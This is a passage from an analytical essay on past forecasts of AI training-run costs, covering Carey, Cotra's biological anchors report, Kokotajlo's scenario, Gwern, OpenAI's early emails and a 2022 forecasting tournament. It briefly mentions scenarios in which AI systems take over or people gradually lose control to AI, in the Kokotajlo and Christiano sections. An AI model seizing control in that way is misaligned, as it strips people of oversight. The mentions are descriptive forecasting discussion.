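The shortfall looks much larger if the extrapolation starts from AlphaGo Zero, which lay far above the fitted line. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's compute every 3.4 months from October 2017 gives about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020, nearly 300 times what GPT-3 used. Lyzhov (2021) compared the largest runs in this way in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, where the trend implied around ten, and concluded that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it.

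*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) refitted the trend to a larger set of 123 notable systems, counting only final training runs. Compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, but that figure covers many modest systems. For the largest models, which matter most for a spending forecast, compute doubled about every ten months from late 2015 onwards. The ten-month estimate is based on only 16 models and has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 17 months.

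When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, similar to OpenAI's. They thought the most likely explanation for this fast growth was that in late 2015 a few large companies began paying for flagship projects such as AlphaGo, which used 10 to 100 times the compute of other notable systems. This jump fell near the end of OpenAI's series and made the slope steeper. After the jump, the largest runs grew more slowly from their new level. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that these projects formed a separate category, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

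The spending data are rougher still. Sevilla and colleagues quote outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The AlphaGo Zero figure matches the estimate based on public rental prices, which Carey had revised down to about $3 million. With either figure, spending on the largest runs after 2017 came nowhere near growing tenfold a year.

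The slower rate changes the forecasts far more than any dispute over ceilings. If compute doubles every ten months from GPT-3's $4.6 million run in mid-2020 and prices stay constant, the cost of a training run reaches Carey's $20 billion company ceiling in about 2030 and US GDP in about 2039. If it doubles every 5.7 months, as Sevilla and colleagues found for notable systems in general, the cost reaches $20 billion in 2026. Falling prices would push all these dates later. At the ten-month rate, Carey's brain-simulation milestone also moves from the end of 2021 to about 2028.

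### From an unsustainable rate to slower scaling

Carey was right, as were Lohn and Musser, that the growth rate could not last, and their argument did not depend on accurate inputs. When costs rise by a factor of six to nine each year, as they do once Carey's algebra is corrected, even a thousandfold error in the ceiling moves the end date by only three or four years. But the trend broke while the largest runs still cost a few million to a few tens of millions of dollars, so its end is not evidence about whether a company would stop at $20 billion or a government at 1% of GDP.

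Lohn and Musser therefore expected compute to keep growing, but more modestly, and future gains to rely more on efficient algorithms, better hardware and specialised applications. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. They advised governments to invest in talent rather than just trying to outspend rivals on compute. Some forecasters in 2022 also gave low numbers for future training runs because the trend had broken.

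The cost argument was not enough to support that conclusion. A tenfold yearly increase may be impossible even though doubling or tripling every year would remain affordable for a long time. CSET's Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million to train. One with 100 trillion parameters would cost just over $2 billion, which they considered well within a nation-state's budget. That is about 1,200 times their figure for GPT-3, so spending could double every year for ten years before reaching it.

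They also had a technical reason to expect a slowdown. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and communication between thousands of chips could slow training. They considered this bottleneck arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They suggested, too, that OpenAI had been slow to produce GPT-4 because it was now adapting GPT-3 into products.

A training run that followed Lohn and Musser's trend would have cost about $9 billion by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's amortised cost at $40 million, or very roughly $80 million at rental prices. That is less than a hundredth of what the trend predicted, but about 17 times the cost of GPT-3 on a comparable basis. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, an undated one-page brief, nevertheless described demand for the largest models as slowing.

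Company budgets have since grown at rates not far below the one Carey thought impossible to sustain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that this spending, which covers the whole company rather than a single training run, has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

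Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the affordability argument again at this larger scale. It suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI can expand quickly for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, but that continued scaling after that "would require an economic transformation". Carey allowed for the same exception in 2018, writing that the trend could last more than a decade only if the economy itself began growing tenfold a year, presumably because of AI.

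## 2020: the spending path in the biological anchors report

Carey asked when growth in compute would become too expensive for any budget. Two years later, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), forecast how large the budget would be, up to 2100. Ajeya Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. The anchors are mostly estimates of the computation performed by a human brain, over a human lifetime, and over all of evolution. She used them to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model.

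Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's *AI and compute*, was one of her two technical advisors, though she said the conclusions were her own. She released the report as an unfinished draft to collect comments. Most critics argued about how much weight each anchor deserved, as she told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview, but a few questioned the spending assumptions.

Cotra's spending forecast gives the cost of the largest final training run at three dates, in 2020 dollars, and a ceiling:

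| Date | Cost of the final run | Growth up to that date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2–8 million | | AlphaStar's cost and a guess about unreleased models |
| 2025 | $1 billion | Doubles about every six months | Recent growth in spending; the resources of AI companies |
| 2040 | About $100 billion | Doubles about every two years | Cash, borrowing and the prospect of transformative AI |
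| Ceiling | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Grows 3% a year | The Manhattan and Apollo projects |

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes most of the reasoning behind these figures and compares them with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The figures include unpublished runs, and Cotra expected a delay between when a run finished and when it was published.

They are also cloud-rental prices. Hadshar quotes Cotra's later explanation that she had used a price of about $1 an hour for an Nvidia V100 chip and had assumed that training would achieve a third of the chip's peak speed. That peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a dollar buys about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

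### From a few million dollars to $1 billion

Cotra started from DeepMind's AlphaStar, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and cost about $1 million at the compute prices she assumed. She guessed that the largest unreleased training run, perhaps for a language model inside Google Translate or Google Assistant, was already two to eight times as large.

This was not a bold guess, since GPT-3, which OpenAI had just published, would have cost about $2 million at the same prices. But the outside estimate for AlphaStar that Sevilla and colleagues quoted is twelve times Cotra's figure, so her $1 billion is comparable only with later runs priced by her method.

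Spending that starts at $2 million in mid-2020 and doubles every six months reaches $1 billion at the start of 2025. If it starts at $8 million, it reaches $1 billion a year earlier. Cotra thought this pace was consistent with the recent growth in spending and with the resources of companies such as Google.

The report's spending path was well below OpenAI's 2018 trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months while FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years, spending would have doubled about every 3.8 months. The cost of the largest run would then have grown from $2–8 million to between $35 billion and $140 billion by the start of 2025. With the ten-month doubling time for compute that Sevilla and colleagues later found for the largest models, and a constant price of compute, it would have reached only $84 million to $340 million.

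Cotra also argued that several companies could be enthusiastic enough to find the budget for runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if all they had to show was promising research or a small commercial benefit. This supports her conservative forecast of $300 million in 2025 better than it supports $1 billion. To get to $1 billion, she relied on the trend continuing and on companies having the money.

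Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned that step in a comment on the draft. He assumed that a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, so a $1 billion run implies a $10 billion project. That was about 40% of Google's yearly research and development budget of $26 billion. Spread over four years, the project would take about 10% of that budget and 2% of Google's total spending. Shah did not rule this out, but he found it remarkably high for something expected within five years. He thought Cotra's figures looked more like upper bounds on spending than predictions of it.

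His objection depends on a project costing ten times as much as its final run. Cotra thought that whole projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final runs, and that the ratio would fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive. At a ratio of two, a project with a $1 billion run would cost $2 billion, about 8% of Google's annual research and development spending. She kept the $1 billion figure until 2022, when a fall in technology shares made her think it a little less likely.

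### Two figures that do not fit the path

Hadshar also quotes Cotra's view that it was "quite likely" that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

A fourfold rise in a year is a doubling every six months, so the growth rate matches the rest of the path, but the level does not. At that rate, $2–8 million would grow to only $4–16 million in the half year to the end of 2020, short of $20 million. The mismatch may be larger, because Cotra offered the two figures as amounts that spending would probably exceed, so her central estimates were presumably higher. If the path continues from $80 million, it reaches $1 billion in autumn 2023 and about $5 billion by the end of 2024.

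None of the other passages Hadshar quotes explains the difference, and this one has no page reference, so it may come from an appendix written at another time. The figures are compatible if Cotra expected growth to slow after 2021, because spending that doubles every ten months would rise from $80 million at the end of 2021 to $1 billion at the start of 2025. Such a slowdown would fit her view that enthusiasm alone could drive spending of a few hundred million dollars per run. But "doubling every six months" would then describe the average over the whole period, not the growth she expected each year.

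### From $1 billion to $100 billion

For the years after 2025, Cotra stopped extrapolating and considered how much money a company could raise. She assumed that the company had already paid for a $1 billion training run and saw a chance to train a transformative model, which would give it an enormous incentive to spend more.

Hadshar quotes Cotra's estimate of the available money. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A handful of executives at each company could decide to spend it. Apple also had over $100 billion and could move into AI within five to ten years. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion each. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for an AI project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.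 She also expected these companies to grow faster than the economy if AI kept improving.

From this she concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by about 2040. Part of that money would go to salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments. Dividing the total by her ratio of 2 to 10 gives the budget for the final run, which she put at about $100 billion.

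Her inputs imply a final run costing $20 billion to $300 billion. A company with $100 billion in cash that borrows $100 billion to $500 billion has $200 billion to $600 billion, and the final run takes between a tenth and a half of that. A $100 billion run is within this range, although the whole project would cost $1 trillion if the final run were only a tenth of the total. The ratio has held up fairly well. In Denain and Wu's later data on three AI companies, spending on research and development compute, excluding salaries and data, was roughly 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs.

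A harder problem is that Cotra counted cash and loans, which pay for buying hardware, but priced the run as a rental. At 2024 prices, buying a cluster costs almost seven times as much as renting it for three months, so a $100 billion run of that length would need about $680 billion of hardware, more than the company in her example could raise. If the run lasted a year, the hardware would cost about $170 billion. A $100 billion run could still be possible, because the company could use or sell the chips afterwards and could rent some of them from others, but somebody would have to finance far more than the price of the run.

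### Two years, 2.26 years or 2.5 years

Cotra wrote that growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 suggests a doubling time of about two years. The exact figure is a little longer:

> doubling time = 15 ÷ log₂(100) = 15 ÷ 6.64 ≈ 2.26 years

If spending doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it would grow 181-fold by 2040 and reach $181 billion, not the forecast $100 billion. Rounding explains part of the difference. The shape of Cotra's curve may explain the rest, because the doubling time entered in her spreadsheet applies at the start of the period, and growth then slows as spending nears the ceiling.

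Hadshar reports a third figure, a doubling time of 2.5 years, as the input to Cotra's model. Cotra's template spreadsheet, which readers could copy and fill in with their own numbers, uses two years. When Cotra reviewed the comparison, she agreed that it made sense to apply the 2.5-year figure from 2025 onwards. At that rate, spending reaches only $64 billion in 2040, and any slowing near the ceiling lowers it further.

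The three versions therefore give $64 billion, $100 billion and $181 billion for the same year. The highest is less than three times the lowest, and that difference shifts the date of transformative AI by little more than a year when hardware and algorithms are also improving. Still, any comparison of actual spending with "Cotra's forecast" for the 2030s should state the doubling time used.

### Would anyone pay before they knew?

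The incentive Cotra assumed after 2025 exists only if a company believes the run might produce a transformative model. In *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a single $1 billion run already sounded close to absurd, since OpenAI as a whole had started with $1 billion in funding. He thought the slower doubling after 2025 was not much of a concession, because it still led to $100 billion for one model.

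Cotra made a second assumption about incentives when she estimated the compute requirement. She reduced the probability of hypotheses on which a transformative model would already have been cheap to train. She told Filan that if one could have been trained for $1 million, somebody would very probably have done it. She also expected that somebody would have paid $1 billion, a sum that many people had "lying around". At about $30 billion, she no longer treated the absence of such a model as evidence, and she scaled the reduction between the two extremes.

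This is hard to reconcile with her spending path, on which the largest run in 2020 cost at most $8 million. If nobody had tried a $100 million run, the lack of a transformative model was weak evidence that such a run could not produce one. A commenter on the draft raised this possibility, suggesting that the market might not be efficient and that developers might be passing up progress they could afford.

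The two assumptions are compatible if companies in 2020 would have recognised a profitable opportunity and paid for it, but saw none. In that case, they spent little because the evidence at the time did not justify more. Filan suggested that a company might also hold back because it thought the run too dangerous, but Cotra doubted that the relevant companies would be so altruistic. She called her adjustment mild because she drew no conclusion at a price of $30 billion, even though somebody ought to have paid that much for a transformative model.

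Cotra also discussed incentives in the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post in which she presented the report. She suggested estimating the economic gains from a transformative model and the share its developer could keep, then working out how much a rational company would invest. A commenter replied that the money might not have to earn a return. Part of Microsoft's profits, for example, had gone to global development because one of its owners chose to give away his fortune.

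Cotra agreed that spending could be irrational but thought companies were more likely to spend too little than too much. A transformative model could be more profitable than anything before it, so the rational amount to spend might be more than a company could raise. On this view, her financing estimates describe how much companies could raise, which is less than the profits would justify spending.

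### One per cent of GDP

For the ceiling, Cotra looked at government projects instead of company spending. She estimated that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, or an average of 0.34% of GDP a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years, or an average of 0.9% a year.

The ceiling takes three steps from there:

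1. These precedents suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years on a project of this kind.
2. Transformative AI would be worth more, economically and strategically, so Cotra raised the figure to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total.
3. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the final run can cost up to 1% of one year's GDP.

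Relative to the economy, a project at this ceiling would be about three times as large as the Manhattan Project and 1.4 times as large as Apollo. The ceiling for the final run also depends heavily on the ratio of five, from the middle of her range of 2 to 10. For the same project, a ratio of two would leave 2.5% of GDP for the final run, and a ratio of ten would leave 0.5%.

Based on US GDP in 2019, the spending ceiling is about $400 billion in 2040 and $2.3 trillion in 2100. The 2040 ceiling is four times Cotra's forecast for the largest run that year, so it has little effect on spending before then. If the cost of the largest run starts at $1 billion in 2025, it reaches the ceiling in 2042 if it keeps doubling every two years, or in 2047 if it doubles every two and a half.

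Alexander used the Manhattan Project to judge whether $100 billion was plausible. He put its peak spending at about 0.5% of GDP, half of Carey's figure, and calculated that the same share of today's economy would be about $100 billion. But Cotra's $100 billion is for the final training run alone, while the Manhattan Project figure covers a full year of spending on the whole project.

One commenter on the draft objected to tying the ceiling to a single country. Multinational companies may depend more on the world economy than on the American one, and a ceiling based on world output would be higher by two or three doublings at most, or another four to six years of fast growth at a doubling time of two years. The commenter was unsure which way the correction should go. A company such as Alphabet could devote a larger share of its money to AI than a government could, because it doesn't have to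 fund an army or a welfare state, but it also has far less money. The commenter guessed that these differences would roughly cancel and leave the ceiling at about 1% of GDP.

Cotra replied that she had considered using gross world product. Whenever she did, she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected coordination to be weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more historical examples, and said she was quite uncertain about the choice.

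The ceiling makes no difference until spending reaches it. If the cost of a run doubles every two and a half years without limit, it reaches about $1 trillion in 2050, slightly less than twice that year's ceiling. If it doubles every two years, it reaches $5.8 trillion, eleven times the ceiling. Raising the ceiling therefore changes a forecast much more if the forecast assumes fast growth.

### From the budget to a median near 2050

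In Cotra's template spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that amount doubles every two and a half years. The $1 billion run in 2025 therefore uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra compared the largest affordable run in each year with the compute requirement, which she expressed as a probability distribution because she was very unsure of it. Her median estimates for training a transformative neural network with 2020 methods ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mainly on how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. Across all the anchors, the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The probability that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution at or below the largest affordable run, after adjusting for algorithmic progress.

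A rough calculation for 2050 shows how much of the growth comes from spending. It starts from $5 million, the middle of Cotra's range for 2020, and assumes that spending reaches the ceiling by 2050 and that better algorithms halve the requirement every three years.

| Input | 2020 | 2050 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest final run, at rental prices | $5 million | $535 billion | About 100,000-fold |
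| FLOP per dollar | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | About 2,700-fold |
| Gain from algorithmic progress | 1 | About 1,000 | About 1,000-fold |
| Affordable effective compute, in 2020 FLOP | 7.5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10³⁵ | About 300 billion-fold |

The result for 2050 falls between the lowest and highest neural-network estimates. Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's full distribution, the probability that somebody can afford the required run is about 46% by 2050. It passes 50% in 2052. Cotra thought the reasons to expect transformative AI earlier than this roughly balanced the reasons to expect it later, and she rounded the median to 2050.

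Cotra considered 2040 the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 the most conservative. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% in her conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in her aggressive version. Most of that spread probably comes from assumptions other than spending. For instance, the aggressive version gives two of the anchors with low compute requirements a combined weight of 50%, compared with 25% in the best guess.

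In the report's forecast, spending contributes more to the growth in affordable compute between 2020 and 2050 than either hardware or algorithms. Spending grows fastest at the start, rising 200-fold from $5 million to $1 billion in less than five years, then about 535-fold to $535 billion over the next twenty-five.

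## 2018 to 2021: figures in narrative scenarios and in developers' own plans

Cotra's report had a budget for every year to 2100. Other writers on the future of AI at the time mostly told stories or argued in general terms, and mentioned money in passing if at all. The most detailed of these stories is *What 2026 looks like*, written in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, took it as given, wrote one of 2023, and so on to 2026. He called it the most plausible detailed path he could manage and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

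### The figures in Kokotajlo's story

| Year | Numbers | Directions only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Largest models about the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Training on images and video as well as text; customers pay for chatbots |
| 2023 | About 500 billion parameters; hundreds of millions of dollars to train; a year-long run | The run takes a significant share of the chips made by Nvidia and others; revenue repays training costs within a year or so; venture capital flows into start-ups |
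| 2024 | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run | Nothing substantially bigger; the chip shortage eases as new factories open; the US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs |
| 2025 | Trillions of parameters; training that cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million | Spending a bit below Cotra's path; developers would rather run models for longer than make them bigger |
| 2026 | None | Bigger models, trained for longer; a new chip shortage; capital pours in and many chip factories are under construction |

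Only the 2023 price is for an actual training run, and it fits the compute figure for 2024 fairly well. 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $330 million at the rental price Cotra assumed for 2020 and $125 million at her 2025 price.

The remark about Nvidia's chips fits less well. About 38,000 V100s running at a third of their peak speed could finish such a run in a year. Even if chipmakers supplied only 3.5 million accelerators a year, a tenth of Lohn and Musser's figure, the run would need about 1% of that supply.

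Model size is a poor guide to the budget in this scenario. Half a trillion parameters is less than three times GPT-3's size, but 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 160 times its compute. The sizes are also hard to reconcile, because nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024 but the models are "trillions of parameters big already" by 2025.

Kokotajlo noted that he was "basically just using" Cotra's forecasts for hardware and algorithms, except that he expected both to improve about 50% faster in the near term. At her rate of hardware progress, compute becomes four times cheaper in five years. At a rate 50% faster, it becomes eight times cheaper, close to the tenfold drop in the story. He added a second tenfold gain from algorithms, and together the two reduce the cost from $1 billion to $10 million.

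He expected willingness to spend to be "a bit less" than Cotra did, but his 2023 figure of hundreds of millions of dollars is at or above Cotra's path. On that path, the largest run costs $125 million in mid-2023, $250 million at the end of that year and $1 billion at the start of 2025. Spending in his story falls below the path in 2024, when companies stop training larger models and spend their money on adapting the ones they have.

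Even with this pause, effective compute grows a lot in the story. If the largest run still costs $300 million in 2025, that is about 65 times the $4.6 million estimated for GPT-3, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply the increase in effective compute by another 100. A developer in 2020 would have had to spend $30 billion to match that run.

When Kokotajlo wrote the story, his median date for advanced AI was around 2029. In the story's unfinished chapter for 2027, AI systems take over. Cotra's median was 2050, although she expected slightly more spending than he did. The difference between their dates must come from other assumptions, mainly the amount of compute needed for advanced AI, which he estimated to be far lower.

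### What the gradings found

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (Spicer, February 2025) scored the predictions for 2022 to 2024, giving each one 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. Of the 35 rows in his table, 19 were scored as totally correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition.

The three predictions that most impressed Spicer all concern money or scale: that revenue would repay training costs within a year or so, that nothing substantially bigger would appear in 2024, and that the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As evidence for the last one, he first cited a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the predicted figure. A commenter pointed this out and suggested xAI's Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Spicer changed the source.

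Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, is closer still. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, gives it 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same review puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶, eight times Kokotajlo's figure. GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025, so much of its training presumably took place in 2024. If so, the story's figure was about right for the largest model the public could see in 2024 but well below the largest run under way.

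Kokotajlo reviewed the story in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Collier pointed out that developers trained some bigger models in 2024 while also shifting towards efficiency, and he agreed. He said his method had been to look at Cotra's work, see how quickly models were growing, and extrapolate.

Collier also credited Kokotajlo with getting the 2023 training cost right, but she restated his hundreds of millions of dollars more loosely as "$100 million-plus". Even at rental prices, the final run for GPT-4 cost only about $80 million, though experiments and salaries would bring the total past $100 million. Kokotajlo's figure was therefore too high for a final training run by a factor of two or more.

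Kokotajlo's prediction that revenue would repay the cost of training was more accurate. Collier cites annualised revenue of more than $2 billion at OpenAI by the end of 2023, many times the cost of training GPT-4, though this may not have covered the company's other spending.

Kokotajlo's predictions were least accurate on chip supply. Spicer found seven chip factories that had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. The shortage did not ease, and Collier thought it had grown worse for high-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators need. Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how fast factories would open, but said his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" for anyone to judge by how much. His story also has the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024, but as Astral Codex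 Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes, this happened in late 2022.

None of these gradings scores Kokotajlo's guess that spending would be slightly below Cotra's projection. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later view that Cotra was "pretty close on willingness to spend". If Alexander is right, Kokotajlo had little reason to lower her figure.

### Why laboratories were not spending more

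In Kokotajlo's scenario, developers stop scaling because larger runs have become hard. A year before the scenario was written, Gwern Branwen asked in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, why companies were spending so little when they could still easily afford larger runs. The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks become more intelligent mainly by getting larger and training on more data with more compute.

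Gwern put GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of graphics chips and cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, assuming no improvement in methods. To mock researchers who found such sums absurd, he expressed costs in thousandths of a Manhattan Project. He reckoned that a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would cost at most a hundredth of the Manhattan Project, or about $250 million if the project cost $25 billion in today's money.

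Google certainly had that much. In Gwern's view, "the limiting factor here is less hardware than human", and he went through the laboratories to show it:

- Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, was too practical to pay for speculative projects and built large models mainly when it could use them in products such as Google Translate.
- DeepMind believed it had to discover the brain's algorithms piece by piece. It would pay to scale up a method that had already cracked a hard problem, but it would not bet the company on one.
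- Chinese companies seemed interested in general AI, but money for surveillance and online shopping drew them elsewhere.
- OpenAI believed in scaling but had no rich parent company, so it had changed its corporate form to raise the money.

Gwern thought few organisations would change course because of GPT-3 and that an arms race was unlikely. He still expected further scaling by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which at constant prices means a run costing $500 million to $5 billion. He gave no date, so the timing of his forecast can't be assessed.

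His account of the mood in 2020 is plausible. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that many readers had dismissed GPT-3 as a "colossal waste" for moderate gains on benchmarks. But the reluctance did not last. In October 2025, he added a note to the original essay that answered his own question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race with "Roughly, yes".

*Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 forum post, drew the opposite conclusion from the same unused budgets. It predicted that GPT-3 would trigger "100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like, with timelines measured in months". A project 100 times as expensive as GPT-3 would cost about $500 million.

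Some commenters doubted that money was the constraint. One calculated that GPT-3 had already used about a third of the compute at which OpenAI's published scaling trends would run short of data. Another observed that connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500. The author thought executives would naturally ask why a competitor had something they lacked. A commenter replied that car companies could have had the same thought about electric cars at any time in the previous fifteen years, but had been slow to switch.

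Nine months later the author conceded that reality had "substantially undershot" the forecast. The author still thought a project ten times larger than GPT-3 was fairly likely within 18 months of the original post, but not one 100 times larger. The author still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but had misjudged how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled the budgets. Even GPT-4, almost three years after GPT-3, cost only about 17 times as much to train, so this outsider's forecast was too high, at least on timing.

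By 2022 a commenter on the post reported that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling". So Gwern was right that the obstacle was largely belief, which can change faster than new chip factories can open. A forecaster who took the low spending of 2020 as a sign of what companies could afford would have set the limit much too low.

The same disagreement about investors came up in late 2021, in a series of published discussions about how abruptly AI would advance. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, expected investment to rise as AI became more profitable, so that developers would be spending heavily on weaker systems well before anyone could build a transformative one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that investors were that perceptive. He thought a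 single group might make a large advance that nobody else had thought worth funding. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had long worked on AI forecasting, also took part.

The growth in company budgets since then looks like what Christiano expected, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose main concern was a sudden jump near the end. The best-known bet from the discussions was on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. These results favour Yudkowsky but are almost no evidence of how fast investment grows.

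### What OpenAI's founders thought they needed

OpenAI's early correspondence shows what some insiders thought about money before any of these forecasts were made. Much of it became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024. OpenAI published several emails in its defence, and more came out in court filings.

The first sum, OpenAI's $1 billion commitment, was largely for show. In 2015 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested a $1 billion commitment, which OpenAI announced. OpenAI later said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The $1 billion that Alexander compared with Cotra's forecast was therefore a pledge, of which donors paid only about an eighth to a seventh.

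OpenAI's leaders say that in early 2017 they began estimating how much compute advanced AI would take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. They wrote this in 2024 to explain why the company had to seek profits, so it deserves some caution. An email Musk sent in December 2018 is better evidence because it dates from the period. Musk, who had left the board that February, told OpenAI's leaders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google, and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

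OpenAI soon made the figure public. In March 2019, when it set up a company that could take outside investment, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, roughly half of it in the form of computing. That $500 million of computing would have been enough for more than 100 training runs the size of GPT-3, at $4.6 million each.

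These sums sound far larger than the outsiders' forecasts because Musk was talking about an organisation's whole yearly budget, including salaries and experiments, while Cotra forecast the cost of one final run. She put the cost of a whole project at 2 to 10 times that of its final run, so a $2 billion project would leave $200 million to $1 billion for the run, about the same as her conservative and central forecasts for 2025. Carey's figure of $20 billion for a company was well above anything in the emails, but it was an upper limit.

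Musk and Cotra differed more on timing. Musk wanted billions a year in 2018, while Cotra did not expect a $1 billion training run until 2025. Cotra's timing was closer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for a few million dollars less than two years after Musk's email, and by 2024 it was spending about $5 billion a year on research and development compute. Musk's "billions per year" was a good guess at the eventual scale, but OpenAI got ahead of much richer competitors years before it spent that much.

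Fundraising explains some of this. A founder may ask for a large sum to impress donors, and one who wants to change the company's structure has a reason to say that donations can never be enough. Musk had his own reason, since he had proposed earlier in 2018 that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, for funding. But Microsoft's $1 billion investment, made when the most expensive language models still cost a few million dollars to train, is harder to dismiss as talk. Forecasters in 2020 could have known about that investment and OpenAI's March 2019 statement without seeing any private emails.

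### Scenarios with no price

Most of the well-known scenarios from these years contain no spending figure. Christiano's are probably the most widely read, including *What failure looks like* (2019), in which people gradually lose control to AI systems. Kokotajlo liked them but complained that they "don't give dates, or durations, or any numbers at all really". He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted somebody to write a trajectory that gave world GDP for each year. Shlegeris said he did not know how to write even one, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

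Christiano wanted to show how AI could go wrong, and his stories work equally well whether the largest training run costs $100 million or $100 billion. A writer who leaves out the budget may have expected a very large one or may not have thought about it, so it would be a mistake to count these writers among those who expected low spending.

Kokotajlo's last chapter is also vague about amounts. He wrote in 2021 that by 2026 capital would be "pouring in" and the number of new chip factories would be bewildering. He got the direction right, but his wording could mean $50 billion a year or $500 billion.

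## 2022: estimates made just before ChatGPT

In 2022 a much larger group than Cotra and her advisers forecast the cost of training runs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. The other 89 were experts on existential risk or related fields such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. Participants argued in teams, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasiveness. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

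### A $35 million run in 2024

In question 46, participants forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased experiments also counted. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that 31 or 32 superforecasters and between 14 and 21 experts answered each of the questions about compute and algorithms. Only five or six of the experts specialized in AI. Hadshar places about two-thirds of the experts in AI or general existential-risk research.

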